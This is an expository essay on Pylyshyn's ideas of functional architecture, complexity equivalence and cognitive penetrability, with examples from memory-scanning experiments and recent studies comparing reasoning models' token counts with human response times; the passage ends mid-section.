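# Functional architecture and cognitive penetrability as tests of what counts as cognition

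## Levels of explanation, programs and the machines that run them

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn developed the linked ideas of functional architecture and cognitive penetrability from around 1980. A system's functional architecture is the fixed set of basic operations and resources that its cognitive processes use, much as every program on a computer uses the same fixed set of instructions. A process is cognitively penetrable if its behaviour changes in a rationally explicable way when the system's beliefs or goals change. Pylyshyn used penetrability to work out where the architecture ends, because if beliefs can rationally alter a process, the architecture alone does not explain it.

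Both ideas address the problem that a regularity in behaviour can have two different explanations, and the recorded behaviour may look the same under either. For example, if a psychologist finds that people take longer over one task than over another, the difference may come from how the mind is built, in which case it should hold whatever people believe. Or it may come from what people know about the things the task concerns, in which case different knowledge would produce a different regularity.

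### The code box

Pylyshyn made the point with an imaginary device that he first described in a 1984 book and kept using for years afterwards. In the version in *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002), an investigator has a box of unknown construction that emits long and short pulses. The investigator soon notices that a pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short pulse, except when a pair of long-short pulses has come first. It would be natural to look for the circuit responsible for this pattern.

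The box has no such circuit. It transmits English words in International Morse code, in which one short pulse stands for *e*, two short pulses for *i*, and long-short-long-short for *c*. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". Someone who traced every wire in the box would still not know the reason for the pattern until they realized that the pulses stood for letters.

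Pylyshyn's essay *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) gives a longer version and adds that a computer model reproducing the pulses would be very easy to write but would reveal almost nothing about how the box works. It also gives a way to tell, without opening the box, whether the wiring explains the regularity. If the box transmits German or French instead, the regularity disappears, although the wiring is unchanged. (German has *ie* in *die* and *ei* in *ein*, with no *c* in either word.) Other regularities might survive the change of language. If the box never sent more than ten pulses a second in any language, that limit would be a good candidate for a fact about its construction.

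The example is artificial, because its inventor knew the code and could separate the two sources cleanly. In people the two mix, and Pylyshyn himself held that our knowledge and capacities together determine what we do. Still, some human cases can clearly be attributed to one source. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) compared his presence at the conference where he was speaking with the mixing of colours. He would have stayed at home if someone had telephoned and persuaded him that the conference was cancelled, whether or not it was. But perceived red and perceived yellow mix to give perceived orange whatever the viewer believes about colour. The penetrability test applies this contrast systematically.

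### Three levels of explanation

We can attribute a regularity to what a system represents only if we can describe its representations in terms that don't reduce to descriptions of wires or neurons. Pylyshyn therefore proposed that intelligent systems have at least three levels of organisation, each with its own regularities, and illustrated them with a desk calculator that prints its results.

If the calculator prints faint digits with parts missing, the explanation is electrical or mechanical and belongs to the physical level. If it takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, though it adds both equally fast, we have to describe the method by which it works on its encoded digits, not its ribbon or battery. That explanation belongs to the symbol level. If it is especially quick with the logarithm of 1, for example, it may store that answer. Saying that the √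 key produces the square root of the number entered relates the machine's codes to the numbers they stand for, so it belongs to the semantic level. For a person, a semantic-level explanation might be that she came to the lecture because she believed there would be one and wanted to hear it.

The last digit of the calculator's answer is sometimes off by one from the answer worked out by hand, because the registers, where the machine holds numbers, have room for only so many digits and the answer is rounded. This error does not fit neatly into any of the three levels. The size of a register is a feature of the machine's functional architecture, which Pylyshyn placed between the symbol level and the physical level. It is not a physical property, since calculators made of quite different parts could share it, and it does not belong to the program for any one calculation.

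What a symbol stands for can make a difference to a physical device because the symbol has a physical form inside the device, and that form causes the device's behaviour. For example, if John is married either to Mary or to Susan, and he is not married to Susan, it follows that he is married to Mary. A machine can reach this conclusion without any information about John or marriage, by applying a rule about the form of expressions, such as "given 'P or Q' and 'not Q', write 'P'". Pylyshyn's *Why "Computing" Requires Symbols* (1984) requires that wherever a rule depends on a difference in meaning, the machine must have a corresponding difference in its physical properties, and these must be the same properties that cause it to behave as it does.

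The same paper argues that the symbol level is indispensable. An ordinary computer passes through a series of states, and a list of all its states and transitions would be a true description of it. But the general rule for adding two numbers can't be stated as a finite list of that kind. It has to be a rule for turning one expression made of numerals into another. So the list would leave out the fact that the various transitions are all additions.

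Varma (2014) observes in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* that Allen Newell, John Anderson and Pylyshyn each proposed levels parallel to the three that David Marr, a theorist of vision, had made famous.

### Programs and virtual machines

A program is a set of instructions for operating on symbols, and some machine must be able to carry out each instruction. The machine's basic operations and its ways of encoding, storing and retrieving information make up its functional architecture. Pylyshyn borrowed the term from computer science, and in later writings he often called the mind's version "cognitive architecture".

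The architecture a program runs on often includes software as well as hardware. In the programming language Python, adding two whole numbers of a hundred digits each is a single operation. The basic circuits of a typical laptop processor can only add whole numbers of up to about twenty digits, so another program, the interpreter, cuts the long numbers into pieces, adds the pieces and carries. The processor and interpreter together form a virtual machine, which is a set of operations available to a program, whether hardware supplies them directly or other software produces them. Long addition is therefore a single step for the Python programmer but a procedure with many steps for the person who wrote the interpreter.

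Pylyshyn remarked that a virtual machine is as much a real physical machine as the one that left the factory, differing only in its initial state. A virtual machine also has its own limits. On the same laptop, a C program that counts with 64-bit unsigned integers returns to zero when it passes the maximum, while a Python program keeps counting. The hardware alone cannot explain the return to zero, because both programs run on it.

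Pylyshyn's chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984) gives a criterion for which machine a program is really running on. An architecture runs a procedure *directly* if, for every elementary step of the procedure, it already has an operation with matching input and output. If it must first combine several other operations to mimic a step, the procedure runs on the emulated architecture, and the original architecture only supports it.

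Similarly, neurons may relate to thinking roughly as the processor relates to the Python program, with one or more layers in between. In an online discussion, *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2000) wrote that, on Pylyshyn's view, the computation that makes up cognition takes place on a virtual machine that the brain implements, and anything below that level might as well be hardware.

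### The architecture as the floor of cognitive explanation

Pylyshyn set out the thesis in an article, *Computation and cognition* (1980), and again at length in the 1984 book of the same main title. He treated computation as a literal account of cognition, arguing that people and computers are both physical systems whose behaviour we correctly describe as governed by rules acting on symbolic representations. A theory of any mental ability must therefore separate the mind's fixed capacities, its functional architecture, from the particular representations and procedures that a person uses on a given occasion. Physical and biological laws suffice to explain the fixed capacities, but explaining what people do with them requires an account of their representations.

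In the book, Pylyshyn develops this into the claim that cognitive explanation ends at the functional architecture. A cognitive theory describes a series of representational states, each of which helps to explain what the person does. If the step from one state to the next contained further representational states, the theory would be incomplete. So he concludes that the architecture must carry out each step without any intervening ones. An account of the neurons that implement the architecture would explain how the brain performs each step, but it would add nothing to the cognitive explanation of why the person drew a particular conclusion.

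The functional architecture also has to stay the same when beliefs change. If hearing a forecast of rain altered the basic operations of someone's mind, we could no longer explain why she took an umbrella by citing her new belief and the ordinary workings of her mind, because those workings would have changed too. We would also have to explain how the belief changed them, and that explanation would need its own set of stable operations. This is why the chapter calls the architecture a cognitive "fixed point".

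Calling the architecture "fixed" means only that it does not shift in step with the content of beliefs and goals, in the way a conclusion shifts with its premises. It may still vary with physical or biochemical conditions. Pylyshyn even allowed that people may change their own architecture by deciding to take a drug or to repeat some act many times, since the change is then not a *direct* result of what they believe or want. The architecture also need not be inborn. Pylyshyn thought that much of our cognitive capacity probably is, but that maturation and practice may add to it.

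The thesis appeals partly because it restrains theorists. If they can invent whatever basic operations a model needs, they can make it fit almost any data, which the 1980 article calls the "degrees of freedom" problem. Matching people's answers doesn't prevent this, because a model can reach the same answers in a different way. A computer, for example, adds correctly using binary operations that children don't learn at school. Pylyshyn therefore asked for strong equivalence, meaning that the model must also use the same procedure on the same architecture.

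Pylyshyn's 1984 argument depends on the assumption that cognitive phenomena form a natural class, and that representations and programs running on a fixed architecture can explain the whole class. He presented this assumption as empirical. If it is false, there may be no single lowest level of cognitive explanation.

### Neural networks

Pylyshyn fully expected the mind to be massively parallel, and so unlike an ordinary computer that one might scarcely recognise it as one. He also accepted that nerve cells working in parallel could implement the basic operations. But he held that no "connectionist" device, meaning a network of simple connected units, would suffice, however complex, if it only passed activation around without processing symbols that stand for things. He thought that some human abilities, including doing arithmetic, planning a trip and working out what a pronoun refers to,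 were undeniably a matter of applying rules to symbols.

Language models are networks of simple connected units, and they now do all three. Either they process symbols in some way that isn't obvious from their wiring, or these abilities require less than he supposed. To decide which, we need to know something about what such a network contains.

A *unit* takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In symbols, with inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and a constant *b*, its output is

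*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*).

A common choice of *f* replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and *b* at zero, the sum is −2, so the output is 0. Raising the second weight to 0.5 makes the output 2.5. The outputs are called *activations*, and the network computes them anew for each input. The weights, which here include the constants, stay fixed in ordinary use. Engineers also use the word "architecture", but for a network's layout, such as the number of layers and the connections between them. This layout may differ from a functional architecture in Pylyshyn's sense.

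*Training* sets the weights. The usual method is gradient descent. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how bad the output is. The training program then works out, for every weight, how *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers *L*:

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over an enormous number of examples. For a language model the examples are at first mostly stretches of text, and the task is to predict what comes next; later rounds reward useful answers or successful solutions to problems.

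Most language models are *transformers*, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text. Each position draws on others (in most language models, only earlier ones) in proportions that depend on the current activations, and further units then process each position separately. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

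The model's *context* is the text or images it is given as input at that moment. A context may hold a question, a page of instructions or a long document, and it can drastically change what the model does. A capable model that is shown a few words, each followed by the same word spelled backwards, will reverse the next one. If it is told that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, it will plan for Thursday. *In-context learning* is improvement on a task from examples or instructions in the context, with no change to the weights.

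A conventional computer has a fairly clear division between the instruction set, which stays fixed, and the programs and data, which change. A neural network seems to change in two ways. Training adjusts the weights, and the same small adjustments instil both general skills and particular facts. Context then changes the network's behaviour within seconds, while the weights stay fixed. If the weights are part of the functional architecture, then a network that learned in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia did so through a change in its basic operations, yet the architecture is supposed to stay fixed when knowledge changes. If the weights are instead stored knowledge, the architecture consists only of multiplication, addition and a few other operations, which a chess-playing network and a language model may well share. A page of instructions can also make the same weights act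 as a translator and, a minute later, as a chess opponent, somewhat as if the text were the program and the network the machine that runs it.

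## Primitive operations and what makes two algorithms the same

A theory of the mind's functional architecture must list the primitive operations, which are those that involve no smaller cognitive steps. These are hard to identify because we can describe almost any mental task in larger or smaller steps, and we can rarely tell from a person's answer which size is right.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon faced this problem when studying puzzle solving for their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972). They asked people to think aloud, then looked for a set of operators that would take the solver from each state of knowledge to the next. One of their puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A solver might start at the right-hand end, where 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 with 1 to carry. The next column is L + L plus the carried 1, so R must be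 odd.

An operator called "work out what R is" would be too large. *Constraining Functional Architecture* relates Newell and Simon's warning that the essential problem solving might then take place inside the operator, making the description true but superficial. Operators can also be too small. If we recorded only each glance and each recalled number fact, a sudden jump to a column on the left, O + E = O, would look capricious. The solver jumps there because of a plan to find a column that leaves few possibilities. In this column E has to be 0 or 9, and T has already taken 0.

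Newell and Simon advised stopping the analysis at operations that involve no further problem solving. Pylyshyn agreed with the aim but thought the advice too vague to apply, because we would already need to know when someone is solving a problem. An operation also doesn't count as primitive just because a computer can perform it. Computers can perform many operations, and their designers chose the basic ones for commercial and engineering reasons.

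The splitting has to stop somewhere, though. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle objected that if we explain one mental process by other mental processes, those need explaining too, and so on for ever. Michael Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* gives the usual answer that the parts must get simpler until physical laws can explain them. In the nineteenth century, for example, Hermann von Helmholtz explained colour vision by three kinds of nerve fibre with different sensitivities, while admitting that he had no anatomical basis for them. Physiologists later found three kinds of cone cell in the retina, and chemistry explains how these respond to light.

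We can often show that an operation is not primitive by finding an intermediate stage in it. People may report one when thinking aloud, although they also miss stages and invent others afterwards. Errors can reveal stages too. A child who works out 52 − 17 as 45 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Researchers who studied such mistakes in the 1970s and 1980s needed many detailed rules to account for them, so subtraction is not a single step for these children. If we find no intermediate stage, there may still be one that we failed to detect. Pylyshyn accepted that his criteria could show that an analysis had not gone far enough, but could never show that it had.

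### Every algorithm presupposes a machine

The size of the basic steps determines which algorithms a system can run. Suppose a machine stores telephone numbers under people's names. A quick way to find a number is *hash coding*, which does a little arithmetic on the name to get the address of a storage slot. If A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on, ADA gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and the machine goes straight to slot 6. Two names sometimes lead to the same slot, but if such clashes are rare, finding a number among ten thousand takes about as many steps as finding one among ten.

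This works only on a random-access machine, which can go directly to any slot given its address. The imaginary machine that Alan Turing described in the 1930s can't do that, because its head reads and writes one square of a long tape at a time and can move only to an adjacent square. It can still find Ada's number, but in a simple version the head has to go back and forth between the wanted name, at one end of the tape, and each stored name in turn. The tenth name is about ten times as far away as the first, so the total distance grows roughly with the square of the number of names, which is also the rate that Pylyshyn gives.

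A third method, which resembles the game Twenty Questions, requires the names to be in alphabetical order. The machine looks at the middle name, discards the half that can't contain Ada, and repeats. This takes far fewer steps than going through the whole list, but the machine must be able to find the middle, which is easy if the slots are numbered and the architecture includes arithmetic. A machine that could fetch an item only by its name couldn't find the middle.

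| Names stored | Slots visited by hash coding (no clashes) | Most names checked by halving | Distance out along the tape, in entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 5,050 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 500,500 |

A Turing machine can run hash coding by emulating another architecture, using many small moves to reproduce each step. It will get the right answers, but the number of steps will no longer stay constant as the table grows. An algorithm can't be described independently of an architecture, because listing its steps assumes a machine that can perform each of them.

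### Weak, strong and complexity equivalence

Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. All three ways of finding Ada's number are weakly equivalent, given the same directory. Pylyshyn held models of the mind to the much stricter standard of *strong equivalence*, which also requires the same algorithm and functional architecture.

In the online discussion that Harnad led, a student complained that the standard would make most AI useless as a model of human cognition before anyone ran it. A chess program, for example, would have to use the same algorithm as a human player. Harnad replied that such a program might still serve as a first approximation, but he saw no reason to settle for just any algorithm that works.

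We can't inspect the human algorithm, so Pylyshyn introduced an intermediate relation that experiments have some chance of testing. Two processes are *complexity equivalent* if their use of time or other resources varies with the input in the same way. For example, suppose one program takes 3*n* + 4 steps to process a list of *n* items and another takes *n* + 10. They are complexity equivalent because each extra item adds a constant number of steps in both. Their totals differ, but a faster machine or larger steps could account for that. A program that took *n*² steps would not be complexity equivalent to either.

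Sorting a hundred numbered cards shows how much weakly equivalent methods can differ. Insertion sort puts each new card into its place among those already sorted. In its plain form, it makes 99 comparisons if the cards start in order and 4,950 if they start in reverse order. Merge sort splits the pile in half, sorts each half the same way, and then combines the halves. It makes between about 300 and 600 comparisons whatever the starting order. (Pylyshyn's chapter gives both methods a growth rate of *n* log *n*, which is right for merge sort, but plain insertion sort generally grows with *n*².) Both methods produce the same sorted pile, so an observer could tell which one was used by timing it on several piles, but not by seeing only the result.

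Complexity equivalence doesn't correspond exactly to the everyday idea of "the same algorithm". It is stricter in some cases. Many computer scientists consider searching a list from the front and searching it from the back the same algorithm, but reaching the third item out of ten takes three steps one way and eight the other. In other cases it is too lenient. To find out whether an even number of lamps in a row are lit, we could count the lit ones and check whether the total is even, or turn a coin over at each lit lamp and see which side ends up on top. Both methods go along the row once, and their times might vary in exactly the same way. So complexity equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

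Pylyshyn used flowcharts to work out which operations can count as a single step. Suppose one program always runs operations A, B and C in that order, and another gets the same result with a single operation, D. If each of the four operations takes a fixed time whatever the input, replacing A, B and C with D does not change how running time varies with the input, so the two programs are complexity equivalent. A fixed sequence of steps may therefore be treated as one primitive operation.

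A loop can't be treated as a single primitive operation if the number of repetitions depends on the input, even if the two always give the same result. For example, if a program carries out operation A once for every symbol in a word, its running time grows with the length of the word, whereas an operation that handled any word in a fixed time would take no longer for long words than for short ones. The same applies to a process that calls itself, as a program for analysing sentences may do when it meets a clause inside another clause.

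The flowchart rule has a slightly awkward consequence for virtual machines. Python adds hundred-digit numbers in a single operation, but that operation is not primitive under the rule, because the interpreter's loop takes longer for longer numbers. Adding two 64-bit whole numbers on the laptop's processor is primitive, because it takes the same time whatever the numbers are.

### Scanning a list in memory

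The psychologist Saul Sternberg reported the best-known application of this kind of reasoning in 1966. In his main experiment, people memorized one to six digits shown one after another. A test digit then appeared, and they pulled one lever if it was in the memorized set and another if it wasn't. They almost always answered correctly, so the useful measure was their response time.

The average time rose in a nearly straight line as the set grew. With *s* digits in the set, it was about

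397 + 38*s* milliseconds.

That gives 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. The fixed 397 milliseconds presumably covers what people do once on every trial, such as seeing the test digit and moving the lever. Each further digit in memory added 38 milliseconds, as if people were comparing the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. That would be about 26 comparisons a second, much faster than anyone can recite digits silently.

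Sternberg could also infer whether people stop comparing when they find a match. If they did, a "no" would still require all *s* comparisons, but a "yes" would require only (*s* + 1)/2 on average. For six digits, that is 3.5 comparisons instead of 6. The line for "yes" should then have been about half as steep as the line for "no", but the two were nearly parallel. Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole set even when the match comes early. Going through the whole set could be quicker if checking whether a match has occurred takes much longer than a single comparison, because people would need to check only once, at the end.

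By the flowchart rule, deciding whether a digit belongs to the set is not a primitive operation, because it contains a loop whose length depends on the size of the set. Comparing two digits might be a primitive operation. Pylyshyn notes that this explanation of the results assumes that the variation in time comes mainly from repeating a primitive operation.

The straight line could also come from comparisons made in parallel, as the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed in the early 1970s. Suppose that people compare the test digit with all the remembered digits at once, but that the comparisons share a fixed capacity equally. With six digits, each comparison gets a sixth of the capacity and takes six times as long. All six then finish together after 6 × 38 milliseconds, so "yes" and "no" answers also take the same time. The serial and parallel accounts describe different algorithms,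 but Sternberg's averages can't be used to tell them apart. His experiment does rule out many other algorithms, including any that checks the whole set in a fixed time, as hash coding would allow.

### Reaction time as an index of steps

Inferring the number of steps from reaction time requires assuming that more steps take more time. Pylyshyn called reaction time an index of the number of steps, and denied that it directly measures the duration of a kind of mental event. Whenever someone thinks that 2 + 3 = 5, some event in the brain carries out that thought. We wouldn't expect all these events to have the same temperature, and there is no reason in principle why they should all last equally long. The brain events for a given elementary operation might turn out to take about the same time, but that would be an empirical discovery.

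*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that processing times and verbal reports can't help us choose between computational models unless each type of state in a model corresponds to a type of brain state. Psychologists would then have to study the brain alongside the program. This requirement may be too strong, because using timing as evidence requires only that the brain events that carry out a given operation take roughly the same time. They needn't have anything else in common. Even so, this is a substantial assumption that reaction times alone can't establish. Pylyshyn's defence was that inferences from reaction time often agree with inferences from other methods.

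Even on a computer, timings can mislead because they depend on more than the algorithm. One run of a program may be slow because the arm of a disk drive had further to travel or because another device interrupted the processor. People may also understand the task differently from the experimenter. Someone who takes "imagine folding this paper" to mean "imagine watching the paper being folded" may reproduce the time she thinks the real folding would take. The same possibility complicates the experiments on scanning mental images.

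A long reaction time can suggest that a task involves more than the operation it is used to study. Psychologists had widely studied how we look up words in memory by asking people whether a string of letters is a word. But people take considerably longer to answer than to read a word, which takes only a few hundred milliseconds. Pylyshyn reported a growing suspicion that the task also involves a more complex decision, perhaps a double check, and that other words might speed up the response by influencing this decision rather than the lookup.

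The model's response times also have to come from the way it works. A program that read the number of digits, *s*, and printed the value of 397 + 38*s* would fit Sternberg's averages extremely well, but we would learn nothing about memory from it. A proper model has to answer "yes" or "no", and the number of steps it takes to reach that answer has to rise with the size of the set.

### Can behaviour fix the form of representation?

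In 1978, psychologists were debating whether mental images are more like pictures or descriptions. One of them, John Anderson, argued that behaviour can't settle what form mental representations take, because for any model using one kind of representation, we can construct a model using another kind that behaves in exactly the same way.

The construction is quite simple. Suppose a model holds a representation *r* and applies a process *P* to it, giving *P*(*r*). Now choose any reversible code *f* that translates the model's representations into a different form, say from pictures into descriptions. The second model holds *f*(*r*), and in place of *P* it uses the process

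*P*′ = decode with *f*⁻¹, apply *P*, encode with *f*.

After one step, the second model holds *f*(*P*(*r*)), which is the first model's new state in code. The same is true after every later step. If the second model decodes its final state before responding, the two models always give the same response.

Pylyshyn replied that this problem is not special to psychology. Any finite set of observations fits an unlimited number of theories. We could even keep the belief that the earth is flat if we were willing to change enough physical laws. Scientists don't treat such theories as equally good, because they want general laws that make sense of many observations and don't need changing with each new observation.

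He also argued that the evidence includes more than the behaviour a model has to produce. Linguists, for example, study the sentences people utter and also ask people whether a sentence sounds right. The judgement that "dog the barked" is wrong is evidence about English grammar, though the judgement isn't one of the sentences the grammar has to produce. Psychologists can use reaction times in a similar way. A model should produce the same answers as the person, and the time the person takes is evidence about how the model should produce them.

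This reply raises a problem for the coded model, which has to decode and encode at every step. If some representations take longer to translate than others, its times will vary differently from those of the original. A defender of Anderson could answer that translation might be a primitive operation that always takes the same time. That would restore the match, but it is a claim about the functional architecture, and we could reasonably ask for independent evidence of it. Anderson's argument therefore seems right if we may assume any architecture, but it is much weaker if other evidence limits the choice, which is why Pylyshyn wanted to constrain the architecture.

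A related problem is that people can emulate other machines. With enough paper, a person can follow the rules of a Turing machine, making one move every second. If we timed her looking up names this way, her times would show the steep growth in the last column of the table above. We would learn how long the Turing machine's tape movements are, but almost nothing about her own memory. Perhaps some laboratory tasks also lead people to emulate an architecture that isn't their own.

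Pylyshyn answered that every method rests on assumptions, and that we should judge these by whether the method keeps revealing interesting regularities. Many of the regularities in reaction times involve about 20 to 100 milliseconds per operation, and he thought it reasonable to assume that operations this fast belong to the architecture. Sternberg's 38 milliseconds falls within that range. Forming a mental image can take more than a second, so we should be more suspicious of treating it as part of the architecture.

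Speed is good evidence against deliberate emulation, since nobody can consciously follow a rulebook at 26 steps a second. It is less helpful with skills that have become automatic, since practice may add to the architecture. Pylyshyn compared this to a compiler turning part of a program into an efficient routine. A fast operation may therefore be part of someone's architecture now even though she once had to carry it out step by step.

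### Reasoning models and human response times

In 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues made a similar comparison between people and *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports how long people took to answer a set of problems and how many tokens of working the models produced on the same problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that the researchers counted tokens because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem requires. Pylyshyn had set aside total times for much the same reason.

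The seven kinds of problem ranged from arithmetic and syllogisms to puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The models tended to produce longer working for problems that took people longer. According to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 between the averages for the different kinds. Arithmetic was the quickest for both people and models, and the grid puzzles took the longest. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 for the separate tasks.

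These results are striking because nobody designed the models to take longer where people do, but they fall well short of strong equivalence. With a correlation of 0.57, the length of the working accounts for only about a third of the variation in human times on a typical task (0.57² is 0.32). The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven averages. Complexity equivalence would require the two measures to vary with the input in the same way throughout, and even that would not show that people and models use the same algorithm.

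Problem length might also explain some of the correlation, because a longer problem takes people longer to read and may give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which concerns reasoning from evidence to its likely explanation, found a correlation of 0.67 between problem length and human response time. After the researchers adjusted for length, the amount that one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote was still clearly related to how long people took.

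The 2025 study drew several critical letters, which Hu and Wang summarise. Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's "reasoning effort" setting made almost no difference to its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that models could write at length even about 2 + 2. They suggested that the length of the working might reflect a learned habit of wordiness. Marin Dujmović argued that people and models can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism, just as birds and cars both take longer over longer journeys. De Varda and colleagues replied that their result was real and worth explaining, but placed it at the "rational" level, meaning that people and models both do more work on problems that demand it, but may do so by different steps.

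Hu and Wang then varied the effort setting for two models on six kinds of problem. The correlations with human times hardly changed between low, medium and high effort. They took this as a sign that training had fixed how the models distribute their work. However, the setting had barely changed the length of the models' working in most tasks, so there was little reason to expect the correlations to change.

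Their results for arithmetic are more informative. They compared easier and harder versions of the same sort of sum, such as sums with and without carrying. The harder version produced longer working in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in figures but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same contrast. Wordiness alone seems unlikely to produce such a specific pattern. This is the kind of evidence needed to show complexity equivalence, though it covers only a few features of arithmetic rather than every feature of the input.

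Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the same data to look for differences that a correlation across problems could hide. He compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, while the models' working was longer when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early. Among the human failures, the fastest quarter involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter 79. The models that failed tended to carry on, and their working contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful working of the same length.

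The data include only each model's first attempt at each puzzle, so we can't be sure how a single model's successes and failures would differ over repeated attempts. The contrast was also less clear on a test of relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors. Even so, the grid puzzles show that roughly the same problems can be hard for two systems that follow different rules about when to stop.

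It is also unclear what a count of tokens measures. Each token requires a complete pass through the network, which involves an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Counting tokens as steps treats the whole pass as one operation, but the comparison with human times doesn't show that a pass contains no smaller cognitive steps. The written working may be more like the notes of a person emulating a Turing machine on paper. We could learn a good deal from its length about the procedure on the page, but much less about the architecture that carries it out.

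## How the cognitive penetrability test works, and objections to it

Pylyshyn's second test, cognitive penetrability, depends on what people believe. He considered it in many ways more fundamental than complexity equivalence, which depends on how long a task takes.

### The procedure

We first measure some regularity in a person's performance, *f*₁. *Constraining Functional Architecture* gives the example of how reaction time varies with the size or distance of an imagined object. We then change one of the person's beliefs, keep everything else as similar as we can, and measure the regularity again to get *f*₂. If the two differ, we ask whether the difference follows rationally from what the person now believes.

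Pylyshyn's example is an imagined object that people believe to be very heavy. Suppose we ask people to imagine pushing a crate towards a wall, from various distances, and to press a button when it gets there. Half of them believe that the crate is empty, and the other half that it is full of bricks. If the people with the bricks take longer at every distance, the change makes sense, because heavy crates gather speed slowly. Some people might even get the amount right. If friction is negligible, a steady force *F* moves a crate of mass *m* from rest through a distance *d* in a time

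*t* = √(2*dm*/*F*).

A crate four times as heavy therefore takes twice as long. If someone's imagined crates followed this formula, we would guess that she had studied physics. It would be strange to conclude that her brain had a special mechanism for crates.

The explanation has to include her reasoning that the crate is heavy, that heavy things are slow to get moving, and that the task is to imagine what would happen. She needn't reason consciously, because she may be using tacit knowledge, which guides what people do even if they can't state it.

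Suppose we tell another group that the crate contains a bomb, and they press the button late because they are nervous. Their times might match those of the people with the bricks, but the belief has merely caused the delay, since nothing about a bomb implies that the crate would move slowly. We could separate the two cases by telling both groups that a friend is pushing just as hard alongside them. This doubles the force, so the times of people who are working out how the crate would move should fall by about 30 per cent. Nervous people will probably stay slow, and they will also be slow at unrelated tasks, such as pressing the button when a light comes on.

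Pylyshyn's 1980 article did not draw this distinction in its summary of the test. It called a function impenetrable if goals, beliefs, inferences or tacit knowledge could not influence it, so the nervous delay would have counted as penetration. The 1984 chapter narrows the test by requiring a rational or logically coherent relation between the effect and the content of the belief.

Pylyshyn thought that such effects need their own kind of explanation because the same belief can arise in so many physically different ways. People leave a burning building because they smell smoke, hear an alarm, or read a note pushed under the door. Each warning makes them leave through some chain of physical events. The warnings have no physical property in common that would explain why people leave, but they all lead people to conclude that the building is on fire. An account in terms of smoke particles and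 sound waves would need a separate explanation for every kind of warning, and it wouldn't predict that a text message in Spanish would also work, but only on people who read Spanish.

### Why new beliefs must leave the architecture alone

The test relies on the requirement that news, such as the earlier forecast of rain, must not alter the architecture. We can write behaviour as *A*(*R*), the result of an architecture *A* working on representations *R*. If the news changes only the representations, from *R*₁ to *R*₂, we can explain its effect by comparing *A*(*R*₁) with *A*(*R*₂). If it also changed the architecture to *A*′, we would have to compare *A*(*R*₁) with *A*′(*R*₂) and couldn't tell how much of the difference came from what the person had learned.

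The requirement also rules out operators that are too large, such as "find the winning move" in a theory of chess, because the move it finds depends on what the player believes about the rules and the position. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had pictured the parts of a clever agent as committees of ever stupider agents, and Pylyshyn added that the agents at the bottom must have no beliefs or goals.

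Pylyshyn also wanted to avoid attributing beliefs too freely. He proposed that we first look for a physical explanation of a regularity, then one based on symbols and programs, and appeal to beliefs and goals only if neither captures it. For example, gravity explains why a stream runs downhill, so we needn't suppose the stream has the goal of reaching the sea.

### What a positive or negative result shows

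A positive result shows that an explanation of the process must include the person's beliefs and what follows from them, but not that every part of the process is penetrable. Someone who has memorized which of her friends are vegetarian will change her answer about Tom when she hears that he has started eating meat. The process of answering is penetrable as a whole, but the operation that fetches the stored answer may work as it did before. Pylyshyn thought that every penetrable process must have impenetrable parts, since something has to carry it out.

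Pylyshyn considered perception a clear example. What we see something *as* depends on what we know and expect, so a dark shape in a foggy field looks like a cow if we know that the farmer keeps cows. But the first step, which turns light into a signal that the rest of the mind can use, doesn't depend on such knowledge. In 1984 he mentioned only this first step as impenetrable. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, Pylyshyn (1999) argued that a good deal more of vision is impenetrable. This view is close to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that some mental processes are informationally encapsulated, meaning that they can't draw on most of what the person knows.

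A negative result shows less than a positive one, because we may have changed a belief that doesn't matter to the process, or the person may not have believed us. Even if beliefs can't affect a process, it may still contain many steps. A desk calculator, for example, finds a logarithm through a long routine that its user can't change.

This is why the penetrability test and complexity equivalence can disagree. Suppose we told the people in Sternberg's memory experiment that they would save time by stopping at the first match, and they still went through the whole set. The search would look impenetrable to that piece of information, but its time would still grow with the number of digits, so it could not be a primitive operation. The possible combinations are:

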